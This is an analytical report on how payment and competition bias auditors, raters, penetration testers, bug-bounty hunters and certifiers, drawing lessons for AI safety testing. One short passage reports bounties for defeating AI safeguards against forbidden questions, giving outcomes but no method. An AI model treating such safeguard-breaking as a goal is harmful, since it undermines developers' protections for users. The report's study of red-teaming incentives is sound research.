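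This looks like favouritism, but bond ratings had no back-check in 1974. S&P may have become too generous, or it may have been too harsh before, when issuers had less reason to confide in it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that it had been too harsh. It too compares the agencies before and after they switched, but it looks at what later happened to the companies. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The paper suggests this is because a contract between the agency and the issuer improves the flow of private information.

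Later defaults are a better test of accuracy than a rise in the ratings. But if ratings rose because agencies had more information, it isn't obvious why they would rise only where the fees or the issuers' stakes were high. Issuers may have both told the agencies more and received slightly favourable treatment in return. Safety testing has the same difficulty, because a client who pays for a test also decides what the vendor can see. A vendor with no commercial tie to the client might be less biased but know less.

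Bias also appears to grow with the money involved. A summary of research in the Review of Finance reports that rating agencies erred most toward optimism on whichever type of debt earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) as from rating corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. The researchers think the most likely cause is that issuers pay for their own ratings, though agencies may also have found some types of debt harder to judge in some years.

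Charging investors for credit ratings, instead of the rated companies, would not remove every conflict, since an investor who already owns a bond may prefer a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which the paying investors' positions biased participants' ratings. Scrutiny from more sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

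Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business, but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings accurate. The incentive condition supports his argument, because a vendor that no longer loses business over an adverse finding still needs a positive reason to spend another day looking for one.

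### Repeat business and rivals

In many American states, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The car's owner chooses the garage, pays for the test and nearly always wants a pass. But the garage can make money by failing the car and selling the repairs, so car inspection is a hard test of the theory that vendors favour their clients.

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, examined individual inspections in California and found that garages helped cars to pass. He compared these with about 2,500 roadside inspections a year, which state officials carried out on randomly chosen cars with no consequences for the driver. For similar vehicles, he estimated that private inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. They could, for example, warm up a car before testing its exhaust or be lenient when checking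 the equipment under the bonnet.

The follow-up paper, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001), examines why garages gave up the repair work. Customers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Over the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage an average of $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market* puts the loss for independent garages at 5.6 inspections a month.

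The one exception was that dealers did not go easy on fairly new cars when the warranty covered any repairs, leaving the owner with little to lose from a failure. Chain stores such as Sears failed cars much more often than independent garages did, and garages with many inspectors failed cars more often than those with few. An inspector at a large business gains little personally from keeping one customer happy, so the firm's interest in repeat business affects the inspection less.

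The comparison with roadside tests is imperfect because owners may have had their cars tuned before a test they knew was coming. That would account for some of the gap and would also fit the exception for cars under warranty, but it does less to explain why chains and independent garages treated similar cars so differently.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes this leniency worse, using 28 million tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations had to compete in other ways. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

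Each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. This effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed in the first place. The researchers estimate that one more nearby rival led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Areas with many stations differ from areas with few in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations were not more lenient when other stations were nearby. They were also stricter overall, passing comparable vehicles about four percentage points less often than stations open to the public. They don't risk losing customers when they fail a vehicle. But their vehicles may have been used more heavily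 than their mileage suggests, so leniency at public stations may not explain the whole gap.

Other patterns point to deliberate cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then stay unfinished until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two unfinished checks for models up to 2000 and only one for later models. Cheating was therefore easier with the older models, and competition raised their pass rates more. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Competition increased leniency more at stations in their first year than at established ones.

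Nobody retested these cars, so the evidence of cheating comes from the patterns rather than a direct count of false passes. Stations that cheated also took some risk. In 2010, the state audited stations nearly 7,000 times, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Credit ratings give more mixed evidence on competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, ratings from Moody's and S&P also rose and became less closely related to bond yields.

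Credit ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's market share grew. In one version of the analysis, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment") grades when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. This is close to Strausz's argument that a certifier with no competitors finds it easiest to stay honest. It is less likely that issuers picked whichever agency offered the best grade, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) also describes a norm that issuers needed ratings from both to reach a broad range of investors.

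Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the evidence in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by allowing for fixed differences between industries and using Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict where it would grow. The dispute is mainly about whether those steps were enough. If Bae and colleagues are right, their finding removes the clearest sign that competition led agencies to give issuers what they wanted, but it does not by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting default.

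The effect of competition may depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market.

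In theory, too, markets with many small competing firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising (Thanassoulis, 2022). New York's garages had little room to specialise because they all sold the same test at a fixed price. A safety-testing vendor might instead become known for finding a particular kind of flaw, if enough clients want it found.

### Familiarity and training

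Brands that buy from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at almost 6,000 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team was all male, had less experience or training, or included someone who had audited the factory before.

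All the audits came from one company, so the result on payment can't be due to factories choosing a more lenient auditing company than buyers would. But nobody assigned payers at random, and buyers may be more willing to pay for an audit where they expect problems. There was also no second inspection to establish how many violations each factory had. A longer list of violations is probably more accurate here, though, because auditors have much more reason to omit violations than to invent them.

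Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the returning auditors' results. They may keep looking where they found problems last time and overlook new ones. Or they may become friendly with the managers, see things from their side, and in the worst cases take bribes. Only the second is a conflict of interest, because even a scrupulous auditor whom the factory had never paid could keep looking in the same places.

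The results on training also suggest that auditors miss some violations unintentionally. Managers in the business told the researchers that auditors learn tricks with experience, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when no children are there during the audit. Missed violations can be deadly. Short and colleagues recount that in 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks, hundreds of people died when the building caught fire. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of them.

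Research on financial audits has often linked longer engagements to fewer audit failures, with more failures in the early years, while the auditor is still learning how the client's business works. But companies in trouble may change auditors more often, so some of the failures blamed on new auditors may be due to troubles the companies already had.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. A large company's accounts take a long time to understand, so a new auditor starts at a disadvantage. A factory inspector can learn the site much faster, and after that a new inspector may be more useful than another visit from the same one. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest modifying their own reform to assign auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

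Some countries have tried to limit familiarity by making companies change their auditors after a set number of years, with mixed results. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Rotation reduces the client's leverage by limiting how much future business an auditor can expect from it. However, rotation also discards what the auditor has learned, and the client usually picks the replacement.

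Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at the next.

### When an honest tester could miss the flaw

In Gujarat, an auditor who took the sample and sent it to a laboratory would get roughly the right answer. If the back-check gave a very different result, the most likely reason was that the auditor had skipped the work or changed the number. A safety tester may work hard, report everything and still miss a serious flaw, so a miss is much weaker evidence against the tester.

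Back-checks can be a weak way to tell a diligent vendor from a careless one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the diligent vendor finds 30% of serious flaws and the careless one finds 10%. A back-checker then tests the same systems and also finds 30% of serious flaws, with the same chance of finding a flaw whether or not the vendor found it. Among systems with a serious flaw, the back-checker catches one that the diligent vendor missed in 21% of cases, compared with 27% for the careless vendor. Telling these rates apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 300 back-checks of flawed systems. A back-checker who finds 90% of flaws would need about 40. If the vendor and back-checker tend to overlook the same flaws, as people with similar training might, more back-checks would be needed.

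The pressure from repeat business probably applies to safety testing more readily than the remedy does. In New York, competition between garages had more effect on results for cars whose tests were easier to cheat on. To pass a dirty car, a garage had to do something improper, such as erasing its fault codes, which might leave traces. A vendor looking for unknown flaws can please its client by stopping early, which may look the same as an honest search that found nothing. But car owners had no use for a failed test, while some clients of safety testers want failures found. The garages' behaviour is therefore a better guide to vendors who sell certificates than to those who sell lists of flaws to fix.

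Mistakes in credit ratings, like mistakes in safety testing, can take a long time to discover. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before they mature. Even with large numbers of bonds and a record of which companies defaulted, researchers disagree about whether payment by issuers and competition made ratings worse. Safety testing is a young industry with a few vendors and rare, unusual accidents, so it will produce far less data, and those who rely on the tests may wait a long time to learn which vendors were careful.

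Factory audits are probably the closest match for the work of safety testing. The auditors had limited time and a long list of possible violations, so they had to judge where to look. Their training and experience affected how much they reported, as did who paid them, so a vendor with no financial reason to please its client could still miss many problems.

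## Penetration tests and bug bounties: payment by the day and payment per flaw

Like a factory auditor, a penetration tester has only a few days and far more places to look than they can cover. The client usually pays a fixed fee for those days, so the tester may stop looking too early. A bug bounty pays only for valid flaws, but people paid this way may report flaws that aren't there.

### A penetration test, step by step

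The client and vendor first agree on the scope and on what the vendor will know about the system beforehand. A narrow scope lets the testers examine one area more thoroughly, but a client can also use it to keep a system it knows is weak out of the report. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 testers, clients and officials of certifying bodies, nearly all in Britain. They found that the market failed mainly at the beginning and end of a job, which left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services.

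No clear line separates an automated scan from a manual attempt to break in. Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards* describes vendors' frustration with competitors that sold vulnerability assessments as penetration tests.

The vendor then quotes a fee for a set number of days. *VulnBot* (2025), a paper on automating these tests, gives an average of about ten days, including four to six for reconnaissance (finding out what there is to attack). It lists more comprehensive scans of web applications at $700 to $5,999. These figures are second-hand and probably describe different products, since even the top price would be only $600 a day for ten days of skilled work. The cheaper offers are presumably mostly automated.

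A vendor can underbid its rivals by quoting fewer days. In the invented example where 20 days of searching find a serious flaw 63% of the time, 10 days find it 39% of the time and 5 days 22%. A client comparing quotes can see the saving but not the lower chance of finding the flaw.

Real testing may not follow such a smooth curve. *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024) argues that good findings do not depend strongly on the time spent, because the work is partly creative, but adds that a tight budget limits the tester's creativity. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) cites interviews in which professional testers said they would never search a company's network for previously unknown flaws, because they didn't have time, and spent most of their days on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings. A clean report from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the network has no unknown flaws.

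The contract also sets what the testers may attack, when, and how. Clients often forbid attacks that could crash a live system or trick their staff. Real attackers ignore such limits, so every prohibition leaves some dangers unexamined. Help from the client lets testers examine more. Some testers in *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), which reports the same interviews, started inside the network with an administrator's account, or had the client switch off its antivirus software because evading it "takes time not skill". This left them more time for harder problems.

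After testing, the vendor usually sends the client a draft report. The client can correct mistakes, but it can also argue that a flaw is less serious than the testers think. A vendor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to concede.

The client then makes repairs, and the vendor may retest them. A retest covers only known flaws, and if it uses some of the days originally booked, the vendor has less time to search for new ones. But if the vendor waits until after the retest to write the letter the client will show to customers, it can truthfully state that the client has fixed the serious flaws. Finding those flaws then need not cost the client a sale, so the client has less reason to drop the vendor over them.

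The letter may leave out details a customer needs to judge the search, such as how many days it lasted and which attacks the rules excluded. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how small Danish companies prove to business customers that their software is secure, reports a workshop on this problem. Participants noted that penetration tests can be ad hoc in what they cover and how, so a reader has to understand a test's aims and methods. One participant described publishing the company's own testing procedures online as an affordable alternative.

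### Buying repairs or buying a pass

Knowles and colleagues cite earlier work by Geer and Harthorne on a conflict built into penetration tests. Clients want meaningful findings, but they also want a result they can advertise. Testers mainly want to succeed, which for them means finding flaws.

A client that wants to repair its systems has good reason to widen the scope, hand over source code and pay for extra days, while one that needs a pass has good reason to buy the smallest test that its customer or standard will accept. Standards often leave that minimum vague. Knowles and colleagues explain that the payment-card industry's standard requires a test at least once a year and after any significant change, but does not require the vendor to hold a certification. Whoever assesses the client's compliance decides whether the test was good enough. Britain's CHECK scheme for public bodies is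 stricter about vendors, which must submit their methods and examples of earlier reports for approval.

Testing contracts are private, and there seem to be no public figures on how scope, price or vendor switching differs between clients who want to fix flaws and clients who need a pass. The expected differences are inferred from the clients' incentives, and nobody has measured them the way Hubbard measured the leniency of California's garages.

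### Threat-led tests of European banks

The EU's DORA rules require large financial firms to buy an unusually demanding test, and they limit the client's control over it. In a threat-led penetration test, the testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm and attack its live systems, while the staff who defend those systems don't know a test is under way. Firms must run this test at least once every three years, according to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*, though the ECB (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, may change the interval.

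The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The table compares them with a typical private contract.

| | Ordinary penetration test | Threat-led test under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Client and vendor agree on it | Client proposes it and the authority approves it |
| Choice of vendor | Client | Client, but the authority can block the contract |
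| Length | Often about ten days | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| Who sees the findings | Client | Client and authority, with progress reports every week |
| Who pays an outside vendor | Client | Client |

The authority can block testers who lack the required experience. The team must have a manager with at least five years in such work and two more testers with at least two years each. The vendor must also supply five references and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A separate provider of threat intelligence proposes attack scenarios, and the client chooses at least three. If the testers get stuck, the client gives them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test what lies behind a strong outer defence.

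The testers have four weeks to write their report, which the client must pass on to the authority. The client must then submit a plan that gives the cause of each shortcoming and a proposed repair.

At the end, the authority attests that the test met the rules. A bank can get this attestation even if the testers broke into everything, though it may not if it ran the test badly. The attestation the bank needs therefore doesn't depend on a clean report, which removes one of the main reasons to prefer a lenient vendor.

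The client still has some influence because it chooses and pays the vendor, which needs its goodwill for future references. A bad report may lead to awkward questions from the bank's supervisor. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same firm during the test, but those officials are expected to work closely with the supervisors on the results. Firms may use their own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but they must hire outside testers for every third test.

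Britain also limits how freely the vendor can word its report. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) sets out the report's structure and contents for a similar kind of test.

The EU regulation took effect in July 2025, and a test can last more than a year, so it is too early to know whether the authority's involvement leads testers to find more flaws.

### How a bounty sets the price of a flaw

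A bounty pays only the bonus $B$ in the incentive condition, with no fee and no renewal to protect. The hunter (the outsider looking for flaws) is paid nothing for a search that finds nothing. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid, so a hunter can also find a real flaw and earn nothing. In the invented example, a finding had to be worth more than $60,000 to justify a day's search. If the hunter had a 50% chance of someone else reporting the flaw first, the reward would have to be more than $120,000.

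Most real rewards are much smaller. Bounties can still work where flaws are common enough to find quickly, or where hunters value the reputation or the challenge.

The client normally decides how serious a valid flaw is, and so how much to pay. Google sorts its open-source projects into tiers and pays significantly more for flaws in the most sensitive ones. The team behind curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, used to work out the severity together with the reporter. The tool's founder, Stenberg (2025), describes this process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

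Reporters benefit from a high rating. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls it "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. The client benefits from a lower rating, which saves money and looks better. But it can't simply dismiss a real flaw. Stenberg explains that the CVE programme, which maintains the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, so someone else can list a flaw that the project refuses to list.

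The client also has much control over disclosure, because hunters generally agree to give it time to fix flaws before they publish. Curl chose to publish every report after handling it, including the invalid ones, so outsiders can check the team's decisions, but a company with a private bounty may publish nothing.

Payouts vary widely. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, up more than 40% from 2024. That averages about $24,000 per researcher. Curl's bounty paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in nearly seven years, or roughly $1,150 per flaw.

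### New programmes draw hunters away

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne between December 2013 and February 2016. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch. The rate then fell in proportion to $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is time since launch, so a programme ten times as old received about 40% as many valid reports per week.

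An individual hunter's expected payoff within a programme fell faster. Later flaws paid more on average, but the chance of finding another dropped so steeply that the expected payoff from the tenth was about 35% of that from the first. Hunters who spread their work over many programmes avoided this decline.

Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. This association was weaker for older programmes, and in the two versions of the analysis that account for age, it disappeared after roughly one and a half to two years. The finding is a correlation, and Maillart and colleagues could not see how many hours anyone spent searching, but it fits what hunters stood to earn.

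Twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a particular set of skills, finds the flaws those skills can uncover, and then stops finding more. They advise clients to keep recruiting new hunters and to raise rewards temporarily after a major software update. By the same reasoning, a client that wants its flaws repaired would change penetration testers occasionally.

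It also makes a low number of bounty reports hard to interpret, since there may be few flaws left or the hunters may have gone elsewhere.

### Bounties for breaking AI safeguards

AI developers have adapted bug bounties to their own products. Google started a separate programme for its AI products in 2025, and at an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April it received more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000.

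Other bounties reward people for getting a model to give dangerous help that its developer has tried to block. In 2024, Anthropic offered invited participants up to $15,000 to defeat a prototype safeguard on one of its Claude models. Complete success meant getting answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge on a modified version. Four people passed every level, and the company paid $55,000 in total.

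The earlier result is more informative than an ordinary unclaimed bounty because the published hours show outsiders that people searched. But a larger group soon got through a similar defence. Anthropic also wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the results cover only the failures it chose to pay for.

### When a report costs almost nothing to write

A bounty relies on false reports being more trouble to write than they are worth. AI tools changed this by letting people produce a long, plausible report in minutes and submit it on the small chance of a reward, while the client still had to investigate it.

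Stenberg recalls in *The pressure* and related posts that more than 15% of submissions to the curl project used to be confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5%. CoClaw, a site that retells the story from his posts, says that a typical report took three or four members of the security team between 30 minutes and three hours each. At 20 reports per real vulnerability, each real vulnerability took the team between 30 and 240 hours of work.

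The project tried to discourage bad reports before it ended rewards. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would have kept out some people with real findings.

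Curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to report made-up flaws. Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the problem, but HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node.

Submissions dropped sharply at first after curl ended its rewards. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. The reports were also much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the confirmed share at 15–16%, even though almost every reporter now used AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI tools were improving over the same months, and it isn't possible to tell from curl's numbers how much each contributed. Curl's experience does show that a project can get many real findings without paying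 for them.

Google kept paying rewards and fared worse than curl. CSO Online (2026) reported in March that the company would demand stronger proof for some open-source reports, such as a working reproduction of the flaw or an accepted repair, which makes the reporter do more of the checking. That wasn't enough to solve the problem. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that from October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through that programme, because the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. The contrast with curl suggests that rewards still attracted invalid reports, though each client judges validity by its own standards.

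The Internet Bug Bounty, which is funded by software companies and had paid curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions in 2026. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

Even good reports became a burden. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026 records that curl received about ten a day for a time that month. The project began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that volunteers could help. It also became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability because, according to Stenberg, many reports describe combinations of settings that nobody would ever use. A client that wanted to hide adverse findings could tighten its definition in the same way, but curl makes these decisions where anyone can object.

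### What AI testers have done to prices and depth

Bounty prices have started to reflect how easily AI can find a flaw. In spring 2026, Google raised its top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million and lowered its payouts for the Chrome browser. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes this as a shift towards serious flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding.

AI's effect on the price of penetration tests is harder to see because the contracts are private. AI competes most directly with human testers on checks for known weaknesses, which take up most of their time. A vendor that automates those checks could charge less for the same coverage, or keep its fee and spend the saved time looking for unknown flaws. A client that only needs a pass would presumably choose the cheaper test.

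There is better evidence on depth. Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl in autumn 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for November 14, 2026. The project had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021 (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). Curl then joined Anthropic's free scanning service for important open-source projects, and in early November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email.

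In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team judged five of the 45 findings to be real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the remaining one would have created the flaw that the finding warned about. The scanner had thus found a genuine problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it greatly overstated how many of them mattered for security.

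A free scanner has no fee or renewal to lose by reporting too much. The client has to sort through the reports, including the mistaken ones, and make the repairs. Two weeks after the email, curl's maintainers still had eleven of the reported bugs to fix, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

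## Security certificates: when the client needs a pass

A long list of bugs took up curl's maintainers' time but didn't lose them a customer. Companies that sell software to large businesses risk losing sales, because many of their customers won't sign a contract until they see a security certificate. In June 2026, during a week of technology events, Scytale, a firm that prepares companies for security audits, drove an LED truck around New York with the message "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). SOC 2 is the security report that American business customers most often ask for.

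A client that only wants to know what to fix can buy a cheaper readiness review, and nobody outside the client will pay for a failed certification. The vendor also gains little from failing a client. The economist Benjamin Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers who charge for each certificate earn nothing by rejecting an applicant. An auditor on a fixed fee still gets paid if it fails a client, but that client may not hire it again.

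Many customers who ask for a security report don't read it. Chio (2026), whose company sells software for checking suppliers, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken* that buyers ask whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether the supplier does what the report claims. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous client of one compliance firm, recalls in *Delve* that quite a few large customers never opened the report, though others sent long questionnaires and asked for the documents behind it. A client gains no sales by paying for a more thorough audit if its customers only check that a report exists.

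Three well-known schemes work as follows.

| | SOC 2 | Payment cards (PCI) | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor examines | A service company's controls over customer data | How a company handles card data | One version of a product |
| Who authorises the vendor | State accountancy boards | A council set up by the card networks | A national certification body |
| Who picks and pays the vendor | Client | Client | Client |
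| Who sees the detailed results | Client, and customers who ask | Client, and often its bank | Client and the national body |
| Who checks the vendor's work | Another accounting firm | The council, on a sample of reports | The national body, on each certificate |

### Laboratories that compete for manufacturers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the protections it claims, the threats they are meant to counter, and the exact product version and settings to be checked. It then hires a licensed laboratory to check the product against that document. A national body reads the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, which other member countries accept up to a certain level of rigour.

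A manufacturer can therefore earn a valid certificate for a modest claim. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed in 2002 against requirements that assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", so its certificate gives little evidence of how secure it is on a computer connected to the internet.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the scheme also rewarded lenient laboratories. A government agency had evaluated products itself under the older American system, but the Common Criteria let a manufacturer shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The national body could withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had handled none of them well. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, however,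 and nobody seems to have given the same product to several laboratories to compare their verdicts.

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) later tested what such approvals were worth. In *Thinking inside the box*, they examined two certified models of PIN-entry device, the terminal into which a shopper types a card's PIN. An attack on such a device should have cost a criminal $25,000, but ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* lists the researchers' equipment as "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire" and some creative thinking. On one model, they reached the data line through a compartment that shops could open to change a SIM card. According to the University of Cambridge page on the project, the card's details and the PIN crossed that line unencrypted.

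The terminals' defences against tampering mostly worked as intended, but they didn't cover the data line. A laboratory that tested each defence against its own requirement could have passed them all in good faith. The attack shows that the evaluation missed a serious flaw that was cheap to exploit, but it doesn't show that the manufacturers had picked a lenient laboratory. In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer and colleagues (2009) blamed both the design and the certification process.

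The approvals may also have lacked the scheme's main safeguard. According to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, a laboratory had evaluated terminals for the British banks under the Common Criteria, but the national body had never certified them. If so, no government official had to read the laboratory's report before shops began using the terminals.

### Assessments for payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards must meet a standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks set up in 2006. The council approves assessment firms, and the client picks and pays one. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while smaller ones usually assess themselves with a questionnaire.

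The assessor interviews staff, inspects settings and samples the systems that handle card data or could affect the security of those that do. The client first proposes which systems are in scope. It can shrink the scope honestly, by keeping card data off most of its network, or dishonestly, by failing to mention a connection. The assessor should check the proposed scope, but that also takes time.

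The merchant's bank is a more demanding reader than most SOC 2 customers because the card networks can charge it for the merchant's failures. The council reviews samples of assessors' reports and can suspend or remove a firm whose work is poor.

Breaches of approved companies are the most visible evidence about these assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had been collecting card data from its network. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

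That defence of the standard casts doubt on the assessments. Either a company's security lapsed soon after it passed, or the assessor passed it wrongly, and a bank holding the paperwork could not have told which. The defence is also hard to disprove, because the standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, and investigators who already know that intruders got in will probably find one that the company had neglected. Some banks have sued assessors, but a few famous breaches can't show how often assessors are careless.

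### The clients most eager for a seal

Lenient vendors are one problem, and another is that the companies that apply for a certificate may differ from those that don't. A company with a doubtful reputation gains more from a certificate than a company that customers already trust.

Edelman tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he looked up more than 500,000 popular sites, listed by a major internet provider, in SiteAdvisor, which used robots to check sites for unsafe behaviour. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest. Sites with the seal were therefore more likely to be rated untrustworthy, though most of them passed SiteAdvisor's checks.

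Those figures imply that untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as other sites to have a seal. TRUSTe would have had to reject about 55% of the untrustworthy sites it certified to make the two rates equal. The percentages can't show whether it rejected very few applicants or rejected many bad ones from a pool even worse than the sites it certified.

TRUSTe disputed the method and some of the examples. It said two of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name were no longer in its programme, and a database error had put another on its customer list. It also said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards distrust, while an accreditation programme like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

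SiteAdvisor rated both groups, so harsh ratings could explain the gap only if its robots rated the kind of commercial site that buys a seal more harshly than others. Edelman reports in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that the gap remained when he compared only "complex" commercial sites. He also found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did appear to identify better sites. So selling certificates does not inevitably attract bad applicants, and tougher entry rules may counter the problem.

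### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for SOC 2, and state law reserves the work for licensed accountants. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. Clients still use it as a certificate, and some companies sell it as one.

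The client chooses which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. Security is the usual minimum. The client also describes its system and lists its controls, such as removing a departing employee's access. The auditor must then design the tests, examine the evidence and write the conclusions. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

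Accounting firms undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which another firm examines a sample of their work. The AICPA requires the sample to include a SOC 2 engagement if the firm performs any. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, subject to approval, so the reviewer has much the same incentives as the auditor.

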